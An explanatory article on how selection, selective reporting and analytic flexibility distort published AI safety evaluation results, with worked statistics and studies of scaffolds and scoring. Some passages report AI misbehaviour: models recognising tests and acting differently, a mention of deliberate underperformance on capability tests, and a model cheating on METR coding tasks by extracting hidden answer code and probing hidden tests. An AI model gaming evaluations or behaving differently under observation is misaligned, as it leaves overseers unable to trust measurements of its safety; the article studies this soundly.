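# Selection and publication bias in reported AI safety evaluations

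## From many test runs to one published result

Selection and publication bias in reported AI safety evaluations is the distortion that arises when safety test results influence which version of a model a developer releases, or which results people outside the company see. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or could do, something harmful. Developers run these tests many times on many versions of a model while building it. At release, they report some of the results in a system card, the document that describes their tests of the model. A card can mislead even if every figure in it is accurate. Medical researchers have known about this pattern for decades. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes how the drug maker GSK ran at least five trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents and published one. The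 others failed to show that the drug worked and suggested a possible increase in suicidality.

### What is under test

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations into tests of a model's outputs alone and tests of what people can do with the model. Both kinds measure danger indirectly. To assess bioweapons risk, for example, testers check whether the model gives accurate information about viruses, or whether volunteers plan an attack faster with it than without it.

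A refusal test sends the model harmful requests and counts the unsafe answers. A dangerous-capability test measures how well the model performs a hazardous task, such as answering questions about virology protocols. Both tests evaluate a configuration, which is one complete setup of model snapshot, system prompt, scaffold, safeguards, sampling settings and scoring method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, and concluded that safety needs testing in each specific configuration. Canada's innovation department (ISED) includes the configuration among the things an evaluator should state in its guidance post *What information should AI evaluators share?*

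In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer varies three of the six parts of a chatbot's configuration and holds the rest fixed.

| Part | What it is | In the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The saved state of the model at one point in its training, also called a checkpoint | Five, from the last weeks of training |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Two wordings |
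| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against harmful use | One input filter, on or off |
| Scaffold | Software that splits tasks, supplies tools or combines several calls | None |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into each answer, and how many answers the model gives | The same throughout, one answer per request |
| Scoring method | The rule and the judge that sort answers into safe and unsafe | A second language model with a written rule |

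Five snapshots, two prompts and two filter settings make 20 configurations. The team sends each one the same 200 harmful requests and passes it if at most 6 answers (3%) are unsafe. A set of 200 is realistic, since *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that commonly used sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Three configurations pass, with 4, 5 and 6 unsafe answers, and the other 17 fail, with 7 to 16. Some of that spread may be luck, so the lowest count tends to overstate safety.

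### Four choices on the way to the reader

A customer reads one sentence about those twenty runs, after the developer has chosen what to test, how to score it, what to release and what to publish.

Developers choose what to test before they have any results, so the choice rarely looks like selection, but it still limits what they can find. A team that never tests long conversations has nothing to report about them. The prompts matter as much as the model. Beyer and colleagues found papers that cut existing sets down to 40, 50 or 100 prompts, often with little or no record of how the researchers picked them. Sampling settings matter too. Research on attacks mostly uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word fragment, while chatbots in real use answer with some randomness. A model that looks robust under greedy decoding may therefore still give harmful answers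 fairly often once deployed.

The answers are then scored, and the result depends partly on the scoring method. Few teams can pay people to read every answer, so a second language model usually judges them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, examined 11 such judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preference by up to 98%. A chatbot that apologizes before helping with a request may therefore get a better score than one that helps without apologizing. In Gringras's data, a cruder rule for spotting refusals would have changed four of five findings.

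The developer will then probably release the configuration that gave 4 unsafe answers, the lowest of the twenty counts. It would be strange to criticise a company for choosing the version that did best on a safety test.

Finally, the developer chooses what to publish. The system card might print all twenty counts, only the three that passed, or a single line saying that the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, within the limit of 3%. The reporting rule, whether stated or hidden, determines which results reach the reader. A reader who sees only the single line can't tell whether the developer tested one configuration or twenty.

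### Four terms, and how each can occur alone

Release selection means using test results to decide which configuration goes out to users. Suppose the developer ships the configuration with 4 unsafe answers and prints the other nineteen counts beside it. Although the developer has withheld nothing, a reader who takes 2% for the chatbot's true rate will probably be too optimistic, because the developer used that same result to choose the configuration. The counts on the card give the reader enough information to see this.

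*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) provides a small example of openly disclosed selection. The researchers had eight snapshots to choose from in each setting but only one bank of 100 prompts, so choosing and scoring on the same prompts risked inflating the result. They split the prompts at random into two halves, picked the best snapshot on one half, scored it on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The scores on the two halves coincided in every setting. The researchers also disclose that in one setting they kept a snapshot for its broader self-reports, although this procedure picked another more often. The paper studies models' descriptions of their own behaviour, not product safety, but a system card could disclose a choice of snapshot in the same way.

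Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. It can happen without release selection. Suppose the chatbot's developer commits in advance to shipping the newest snapshot with the shorter prompt and the filter on, whatever the tests find. A failed run looks like a broken run, so the engineers check the seventeen failures for faults in the setup, find a plausible one in most of them, and leave those runs out of the card as unreliable. They don't check the three passes as carefully. They believe each reason for excluding a run, but most of the runs left in the card are passes.

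The condition "because of what they show" is important to that definition. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* includes the same condition when it describes selective reporting in medicine as publishing a subset of the recorded variables, chosen on the basis of the results. A difference between what was planned and what was published is therefore only a reason to look closer. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, say that such a discrepancy does not establish bias by itself, and that its meaning depends on when the change was made, how it was justified, how openly it was disclosed and how it relates to the results. ISED recommends "selective disclosure", a different practice despite the similar name, in which developers withhold hazardous question sets or working attack methods that could help a malicious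 user but can still publish every score.

Publication bias distorts a whole body of published results when favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones. It can occur even if no company selects among its own results. Suppose twenty developers each test one chatbot configuration, release it on schedule and intend to publish the result. The three whose chatbots pass have little to explain and publish within a week. The seventeen whose chatbots fail spend most of a year working out what went wrong before they write it up. Anyone who surveys the field after six months will find three reports, all of them passes, even though nobody has suppressed a result. Medical researchers call this time lag bias.

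Not publishing a trial at all does more damage, and antidepressants are again the best-documented case. McGauran and colleagues describe a comparison of trial reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 that were published conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Rejection by journals seems to explain little of this. In one follow-up of 124 unpublished studies, journals had rejected only 6. Researchers most often said they had not submitted their work because of negative results or a lack of interest, time or other resources, and none of these reasons is peculiar to medicine.

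Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose prompts, scoring rules, exclusions and statistics after seeing results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies the use of language models to label text in research, distinguishes choices that shape the data, such as model settings, from choices made in the analysis, such as which outliers to drop. The risks from these two kinds of choice add up.

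Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how flexibility in analysis misleads researchers who are not looking for a particular answer. Let *y* be the data, φ all the decisions in an analysis, and T the resulting test statistic. In a preregistered test, the researcher fixes φ in a published plan and then computes T(y; φ). Other researchers try many versions of φ on the same data and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most of the problem comes from a third case, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

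The chatbot's team can do this with a single configuration, already released, and a single run that it publishes in full. The team reads the 200 answers before deciding what counts as unsafe, and nine look doubtful. Four of the nine refuse the request and then add general advice that could be found in any library, so the team writes a rule that treats such answers as safe. The judge applies the rule and counts 5 unsafe answers, so the chatbot passes. The rule is reasonable, and the team has no second result to withhold because it never computed another count. But if only five answers had looked doubtful, nobody would have thought about library advice, and a stricter rule would have been just as easy to defend.

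The definition of an outcome can greatly change a trial's conclusion. In a reanalysis that Prieto and colleagues cite, researchers applied eight definitions of a bleeding outcome to the data from one randomised trial. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis did not establish that the original investigators had reported selectively.

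### Which result flatters depends on the test

In a refusal test, it is tempting to report the result from the safest configuration, with the filter on, the stricter prompt, and the model snapshot that gave the fewest harmful responses. If users get that same configuration, the result at least describes a system in use, though it probably makes that system look safer than it is.

In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is again the reassuring one, but a developer can get it by not trying very hard. Capability elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers who skip this work may underestimate the model's abilities. It advises evaluators to record which settings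 they tried, which they discarded and why. This advice covers capability tests but not refusal tests.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer puts 100 questions on hazardous virology to its twenty configurations, that a pass means at most 30 correct answers, and that the scores run from 18 to 41. The 41 is the more relevant score, because a malicious user picks his own configuration and will look for the one that scores highest. The developer may be tempted to report the 18, which came from the configuration that drew out the least ability and shows little about the risk. The input filter also affects refusal and capability tests differently. A fair refusal test includes the filter if the product ships with it, but in a capability test the filter may hide what someone who got round it would find. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025)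 argues for testing both with and without safeguards, and for treating capability scores as lower bounds.

Developers have a motive as well as an opportunity to bias reported results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions that a developer could deliberately train a system to underperform on capability tests, and might do so if it benefits from the system seeming less capable.

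Selection can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Researchers who publish a new attack want it to succeed, and according to Beyer and colleagues, most such papers report the setting that yields the highest success rate for the resources available. A careful evaluator who always reports the highest of many capability scores introduces a milder form of the same bias, because some of that maximum will be luck.

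### Test recognition and leaked questions

A model can also earn a good score because it recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal activations of each of six models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that recognition can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. How much recognition changes behaviour is unsettled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models which say they are under test behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment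 assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

That problem affects the chatbot's answers, so it can occur even if a developer runs one configuration once and publishes everything. Selective reporting is a separate problem, since a developer whose chatbot never noticed a test could still publish the best of twenty runs. The two can compound. If some snapshots recognise the 200 requests as a test and behave better as a result, a team that picks the snapshot with the lowest count will tend to pick one of those.

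Leakage, or contamination, occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. According to ISED, this usually happens because evaluators publish a question set and later models are trained on it. Beyer and colleagues show the effect on safety tests, where a model trained to resist attacks on one set of prompts looks more robust when researchers test it on the same or similar prompts. Keeping questions private protects against leakage but doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to report.

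A team may reword its system prompt repeatedly, checking each version against the same 200 requests, until the count falls below 7. The requests never enter the training data, so this is selection rather than leakage, but the final score is inflated for a similar reason, because the team fitted the prompt to the requests. For capability tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends keeping a separate set, typically 20 to 30% of the items, that nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

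## How much measured safety changes with the configuration

Choosing among results can distort a report only as much as the results differ. If all twenty configurations of the invented chatbot had given 9 unsafe answers, it would not have mattered which result the developer published. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much real scores change when researchers keep the models and questions the same and change another part of the test.

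### Six models and three scaffolds

The most detailed evidence on safety scores comes from Gringras. The October 2026 revision of his study covers the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

Each model answered the same questions in four configurations that differed in scaffold. In the simplest, the model received the question directly. ReAct let the model reason in steps and use basic tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the draft answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. Under map-reduce, the model split a question into sub-questions, answered each one separately and combined the answers.

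The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard question sets. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

Gringras preregistered his hypotheses, scoring rules and a margin of 2 percentage points within which he would treat a scaffold as making no practical difference. He reports that he departed from this plan by adding a sixth model and changing the main regression. He also replaced his original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, and kept the old ones as a control. He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of those he dropped were answers to the sycophancy questions from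 Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model run by mistake in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with the direct configuration, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin. With map-reduce, 68.6% were safe, a fall of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark, and on TruthfulQA it means correct, so the next table gives the benchmarks separately, with changes from the direct configuration rounded to whole percentage points.

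| Benchmark | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The multi-agent scaffold has a small average effect because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy mostly offset a large loss on BBQ. A developer with a multi-agent product could accurately report an improvement by quoting TruthfulQA or a decline by quoting BBQ. Benchmark choice accounts for 15.1% of the variation in outcomes in this study, and scaffold choice accounts for 0.5%.

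The effect of map-reduce also varies by model. It lowered the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points and that of DeepSeek V3.2 by 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained slightly less than a point. Gringras built most of his testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, so he repeated the analysis without that model and found an average fall of 5.6 points under map-reduce.

### The same questions with and without answer options

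Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, which affected the map-reduce results. Gringras recorded what the model received at each step in a sample of 150 map-reduce runs. The answer options appeared in half of the inputs to the splitting step but almost never in the sub-questions. The model saw the options again only when it combined its answers. Gringras then reran 200 questions on each of five models with the options restored to every sub-question. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models and none of it for Llama 4. Part of the loss under map-reduce may therefore come from a change in the question rather than less safe behaviour.

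To look at this more directly, he asked five models 220 questions, each once with answer options and once as an open question. He fixed the design before collecting the data but treats the experiment as exploratory.

| Question set | With options | Open question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
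| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the three safety benchmarks were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open form, which has no answer options. Under a hypothetical company policy requiring 95% safe answers on BBQ, these models taken together would fail with answer options and pass without them.

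The gap may reflect the different scoring methods for the two forms rather than better behavior when the models answer freely. A program scores multiple-choice answers by finding the letter the model chose and comparing it with the answer key. A second language model judges open answers, using a different written rule for each benchmark. A vague answer to an open question may satisfy the judge, but a model that has to pick a letter cannot be vague. If the judge is lenient, the score rises even though the model is no safer.

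Gringras was more confident that leniency was not the cause in an earlier post about the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. He argued that a lenient judge would also have raised the scores on the two sets that do not test safety, and those scores did not rise. He no longer draws that conclusion in the revised paper, because a judge with a separate rule for each benchmark can be lenient on one and strict on another. The paper reports that a language model checked 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but Gringras says that people rescoring the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts would provide stronger evidence.

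The post also gives a larger gap for BBQ, 16.2 points instead of 4.8, so estimates of how much scores depend on method can themselves depend on method. The score for open questions is 99.2% in both versions. The revision changed only the multiple-choice score, from 83.0% to 94.3%.

The cause of the gap matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know how the model treats users, but little to someone choosing which result to publish, because the open form gives the better number either way. Gringras says in the post that no major system card he had reviewed stated which form the developer had used.

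### Opposite effects on two models

On the sycophancy questions, the average hides large effects on individual models. In each question, a fictional user gives a self-description and then asks for an opinion. The score is the share of answers that do not simply agree with the user. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with valid data barely moved, from 33.8% to 34.2%.

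Gringras examined the sub-questions that the models wrote for themselves for an explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 carried the user's politics, values or opinions into a sub-question in about half of the cases, and Llama 4 did so in about a quarter. Across the models, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic when this happened and 60.3% when it did not. He found this pattern after seeing the data, and it does not establish a cause.

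The form of the question also changes which model looks best. With answer options, GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic of the five, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. With open questions, Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 75.0% to 60.0%. Each company could choose the form in which its own model scores higher. Readers can't infer from the average effect of a scaffold or question form which way it moved a particular model's score.

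### How a specification curve works

After collecting a model's answers, the analyst must still make choices such as which benchmarks to pool and how to treat answers that the scoring program cannot read. A specification curve shows how the result varies with these choices. To build one, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis once for every combination of options, and plots the estimates in order of size. A grid under the plot shows which options produced each estimate.

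Of the 200 answers from the previous section's invented chatbot, five were clearly unsafe and four were the refusals that added library advice. Suppose two further answers came back empty. The team has to decide whether the library advice counts as unsafe, and whether to leave out the empty answers or count them as unsafe. These two choices, with two options each, make four specifications.

| Library advice | Empty answers | Unsafe answers | Limit of 3% |
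|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Left out | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | Pass |
| Safe | Unsafe | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | Fail |
| Unsafe | Left out | 9 of 198 (4.5%) | Fail |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 11 of 200 (5.5%) | Fail |

All four rows describe the same 200 answers. If a team published only the first row, its calculation would be correct, but readers would not see that the pass depends on both choices going the same way.

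Gringras's main curve has 18 specifications, one for each combination of three choices. He pooled the benchmarks in three ways (all four, without sycophancy, or without XSTest and OR-Bench), pooled the models in three ways (all six, without Claude Opus 4.6, or without DeepSeek V3.2), and either counted unreadable answers as unsafe or left them out. For each specification, he calculated an odds ratio by dividing the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means that safe answers were less likely with the scaffold.

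All 18 odds ratios for map-reduce are statistically significant and lie between 0.51 and 0.73. A second, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, 256 of which include map-reduce. The odds ratio is below 1 in 249 of those 256, and significantly below 1 in 233. The average effect of map-reduce on these benchmarks does not look clearly good under any of the reasonable choices tried.

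The multi-agent scaffold's result is less stable. In the main analysis its odds ratio is 0.95, a slight fall in safety, and the effect is significant in 15 of the 18 specifications. In the exploratory curve, 74.2% of specifications show a significant improvement. A researcher who ran only one analysis could have published either finding in good faith and, as Gringras points out, would not have seen the disagreement.

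A curve like this has limits. Every specification reuses the same answers, so 18 significant results are not 18 independent confirmations. The analyst also decides which choices to include. Gringras had listed 29 in his plan and expected to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications. The results also depend on the statistical method. His first version did not account for several models having answered the same questions. When he corrected this, 13 of the 54 estimates for the three scaffolds became significant.

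A curve also doesn't reveal a mistake that all its specifications share. While testing some commercial scaffolds, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on the questions about AI facts. His program looked for a capital letter as the model's answer, so it read the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. The gap shrank to 15 points after he fixed this. He found the mistake, which the curve had not shown, by reading the answers.

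The scoring program also affected results in the main study. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers. In one BBQ test, it scored 76.7% when the program took the first answer in the text and 93.0% when the program took the last. Taking the last is clearly the better rule here, but a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which rule the evaluator used. Keyword scoring produced a larger error. When Gringras used keywords to detect leaked information in a scaffold's intermediate steps, he measured a rate of 39.3%, which fell to 4.4% with a language-model judge.

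### How often the winner changes

Evaluators can get different results even when none of them favors a particular result. The post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a joint exercise from late 2024 in which government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same model the same mathematics test, and each got a different score. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and how long it let an answer run.

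In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) measured how far such choices can change a ranking. He tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions. Of these questions, 3,000 test capability and 679 come from TruthfulQA, so the ranking is mainly one of capability, not safety. He used 26 configurations that an evaluator could defend and left out any designed to trick a model. Twenty-four combine six orders of the answer options with four ways of wording and labelling the question. In the other two, the evaluator ignores the model's written answer and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

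Four different models came first in at least one configuration.

| Way of asking | Configurations | First places |
|---|---|---|
| Options labelled A. B. C. D. | 6 | gemma4-31b 6 |
| Options labelled (A) (B) (C) (D) | 6 | gemma4-31b 6 |
| Options labelled with digits | 6 | qwen3-14b 6 |
| Explicit request for the letter of the answer | 6 | gemma4-31b 4, qwen3-14b 2 |
| Option with the highest probability | 2 | llama3.3-70b 1, mixtral-8x7b 1 |

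The first two models usually won by wide margins, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won by one and three questions, so their wins were close to chance. Even so, mixtral-8x7b had ranked eleventh of twelve in Parupudi's reference configuration. With the same model files and questions, gemma4-31b's score ranged from 31% to 89%.

Most of this instability came from the scoring method. Models averaged 60% accuracy when a question counted only if they got it right in every order of the options. They averaged 40% when they had to be right under every wording, and 31% under every scoring method. Some evaluators might reject probability scoring for chatbots, and the effect would be smaller without it. The number of winners also depends on the questions, falling from four to three when Parupudi leaves out TruthfulQA.

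In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found similar reversals on benchmarks closer to safety. They tested three small open models on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, bias, hate speech and unnecessary refusals, and varied the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On every benchmark, the order of at least one pair of models depended on the configuration. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred. They also ran one of the models through three widely used testing packages, with settings as similar as possible, and its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages score different things under the same test name, so these gaps, like the one between question forms, don't show a change in the model's behaviour.

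The paper includes a measure of how often the configuration changes a pass into a fail. If *n* is the number of configurations and *p* is the share that pass, the proportion of pairs that give opposite verdicts is

2*n* / (*n* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*).

The invented chatbot passed in 3 of 20 configurations, so *p* is 0.15 and the result is about 0.27. Two evaluators who each picked a different configuration at random would disagree roughly a quarter of the time about whether the chatbot passed.

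Beyer and colleagues tested a small Llama model on harmful requests, running one automated attack under several setups, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time when the model had a system prompt, and 47% of the time when it did not. They add that researchers often do not report such settings clearly. Small question sets add further uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on half of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

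### Three readings of one time horizon

The clearest case of a single scoring decision changing a number that matters for risk is METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A long horizon is one sign that a model might carry out extended work, including AI research, without human help. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

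GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built an exploit into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR therefore had to decide how to score cheating attempts, and it published the result under three scoring rules.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
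|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, and METR leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest reading is more than twenty times the lowest. The choice of reading also changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

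Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out left METR without any data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

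A developer that wanted its model to seem less dangerous would prefer the 11.3-hour figure. METR's usual rule produces that figure, so there is no reason to think that anyone picked it for being low. But if METR had published it alone, readers could not have known how much the result depended on the treatment of cheating. Because METR published all three figures, readers don't have to trust a hidden choice among them.

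This openness covers only the scoring rule. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so a different configuration might have produced different results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

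### Room for selection is not evidence of selection

None of this shows that a developer has taken advantage of the variation. Gringras, Parupudi, and Li and colleagues chose the configurations themselves and published the results for all of them. Li and colleagues use the phrase "adversarial harness selection" for what an evaluator could do within a fixed list of settings, and they did not look for a company that had done it. Parupudi used only defensible settings to show that an honest evaluator can change a score.

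The room for selective reporting probably also differs between tests. Gringras studied bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not dangerous knowledge or deception. His scaffolds were standard designs, not finished products. If a developer's product always runs in one configuration and the developer reports that configuration, it has fewer results to choose from than a researcher with a grid of 26. Only a company's own record of its runs would show whether it picked its published figures from a wider set, and none of these researchers had such a record.

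## Why the best of many results overstates safety

If a developer picks its published figure from a wider set of runs, probability theory can be used to estimate roughly how wrong that figure will be. The error arises when chance affects each result and the selection favours the luckiest one, even if every configuration is equally unsafe and the developer has no bad intent.

### The chance that at least one configuration passes

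Each of the invented chatbot's 20 configurations answered 200 harmful requests and passed if at most 6 answers, or 3%, were unsafe. Suppose that the snapshot, the system prompt and the filter make no difference, and that every configuration has a true failure rate of 5%, meaning that it would answer 5% of an unlimited supply of similar requests unsafely. Then none of the 20 deserves to pass.

A test of 200 requests finds 10 unsafe answers on average, but a single test may find more or fewer. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count, puts the chance of 6 or fewer at 0.124. Call this chance *p*. One configuration then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, so that one configuration's luck gives no information about another's, all *k* configurations fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

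1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 20 configurations, the probability of at least one pass is 0.93, so a developer with only unsafe configurations would almost always have a pass to show. The next table uses the same invented numbers and also gives the average failure rate in the best result.

| Configurations tested | Chance of at least one pass | Average failure rate in the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 5.0% |
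| 5 | 0.48 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 2.4% |
| 50 | Above 0.99 | 1.9% |

The first few extra attempts cause most of the overstatement. Testing six configurations gives a better than even chance that at least one passes, while going from 20 to 50 lowers the best result by only half a point.

Chance alone could explain the chatbot's original results of three passes and unsafe-answer counts from 4 to 16. Twenty configurations with the same 5% failure rate would produce two or three passes on average and a similar spread of counts. The results therefore don't show that the configuration with 4 unsafe answers was safer than the one with 16.

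A longer test reduces the effect of luck. If each of the twenty configurations answered 2,000 requests under the same 3% limit, the chance of any passing would be below one in a thousand, and the best result would show a failure rate of about 4%.

### What shared prompts change

The formula assumes independent results, but the chatbot's results are not independent because all twenty configurations answered the same 200 requests. If the set happens to contain few of the requests that the chatbot handles badly, all twenty counts will be low together, so the developer has fewer separate chances of a lucky result. In the extreme case, all the counts are equal, and the chance of a pass stays at 0.12 however many configurations the team tests. If each pair of counts has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 0.58 by a normal approximation, and the best result averages about 3% instead of the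 2.4% for independent results.

Shared prompts therefore reduce what a developer gains by choosing the best result, but they don't correct for unrepresentative prompts. If the 200 requests were easy, all twenty counts are too low, and so is their average. The team would need new requests to detect this, because running the winner again on the same ones would not reveal it.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, worked out how much the correlation between variants' scores matters on capability leaderboards. They considered a company that privately tests 27 variants of a model, submits the best one and claims to beat a rival. In their scenarios, the company's lead has to clear the same statistical threshold as if it had picked the best of 5 to 19 independent variants. That number is lower when the variants' scores are more closely correlated.

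The correlation is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has about 14,000 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. When all the questions were pooled, the versions' answers had a correlation of about 0.9. But the leaderboard score weights the two benchmarks equally, and the correlation between the versions' overall scores was only 0.46. It was lower because the versions agreed much less on maths, and GSM8K contributed about 91% of the random error in the overall score because it has fewer questions.

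That low figure depends on treating MMLU's individual questions as the random draws. When Yang and Chen treated its 57 subjects as the draws instead, the correlation between scores rose to 0.92. A developer therefore can't dismiss selection just because its variants answer most questions alike. The same problem could arise with a safety score that averages a short set of prompts with a long one, though Yang and Chen did not test that.

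### When the configurations really differ

The experiments in the previous section show that changes to prompts and filters sometimes matter, so some of the winner's lead may be real. How much is real depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true failure rates across configurations, and σ, the standard deviation of the random error in one test.

Each observed rate is a true rate plus luck, so the variance of the observed rates is τ² + σ². Only τ² of that comes from real differences. Among all configurations that beat the average by a given amount, the real advantage is smaller by the same proportion. The share of the lead that survives a fresh test is

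τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This loss of part of the lead is called shrinkage, or regression to the mean. The formula is exact when both the true rates and the luck follow a normal distribution, and it holds for the winner as well as for any other configuration. The developer chose the winner using the observed rates, so knowing that it won adds no information beyond its own observed rate.

Suppose the chatbot's configurations have an average true rate of 5% and a τ of 1 percentage point, so that about two thirds of them lie between 4% and 6%. With 200 requests, σ is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 200, or 1.54 points, and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 1.84 points. The best of 20 normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 3.4 points, so the developer will report a failure rate of about 1.6%. The share of this lead that reflects a lower true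 rate is 1 / (1 + 1.54²), or 0.30, which is 1.0 of the 3.4 points. On a fresh set of requests, the same configuration should give about 4.0% unsafe answers.

Choosing helped the developer, since 4.0% is better than the average of 5.0%. But the published lead over that average is more than three times the real one, and the chosen configuration, which passed comfortably at 1.6%, would more likely than not fail a second test. Longer tests improve both the choice of configuration and the accuracy of the reported result, as the next table shows for the same invented configurations.

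| Requests per configuration | Share of the lead that survives | Best result reported | Expected on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 500 | 0.51 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 2.9% | 3.3% |

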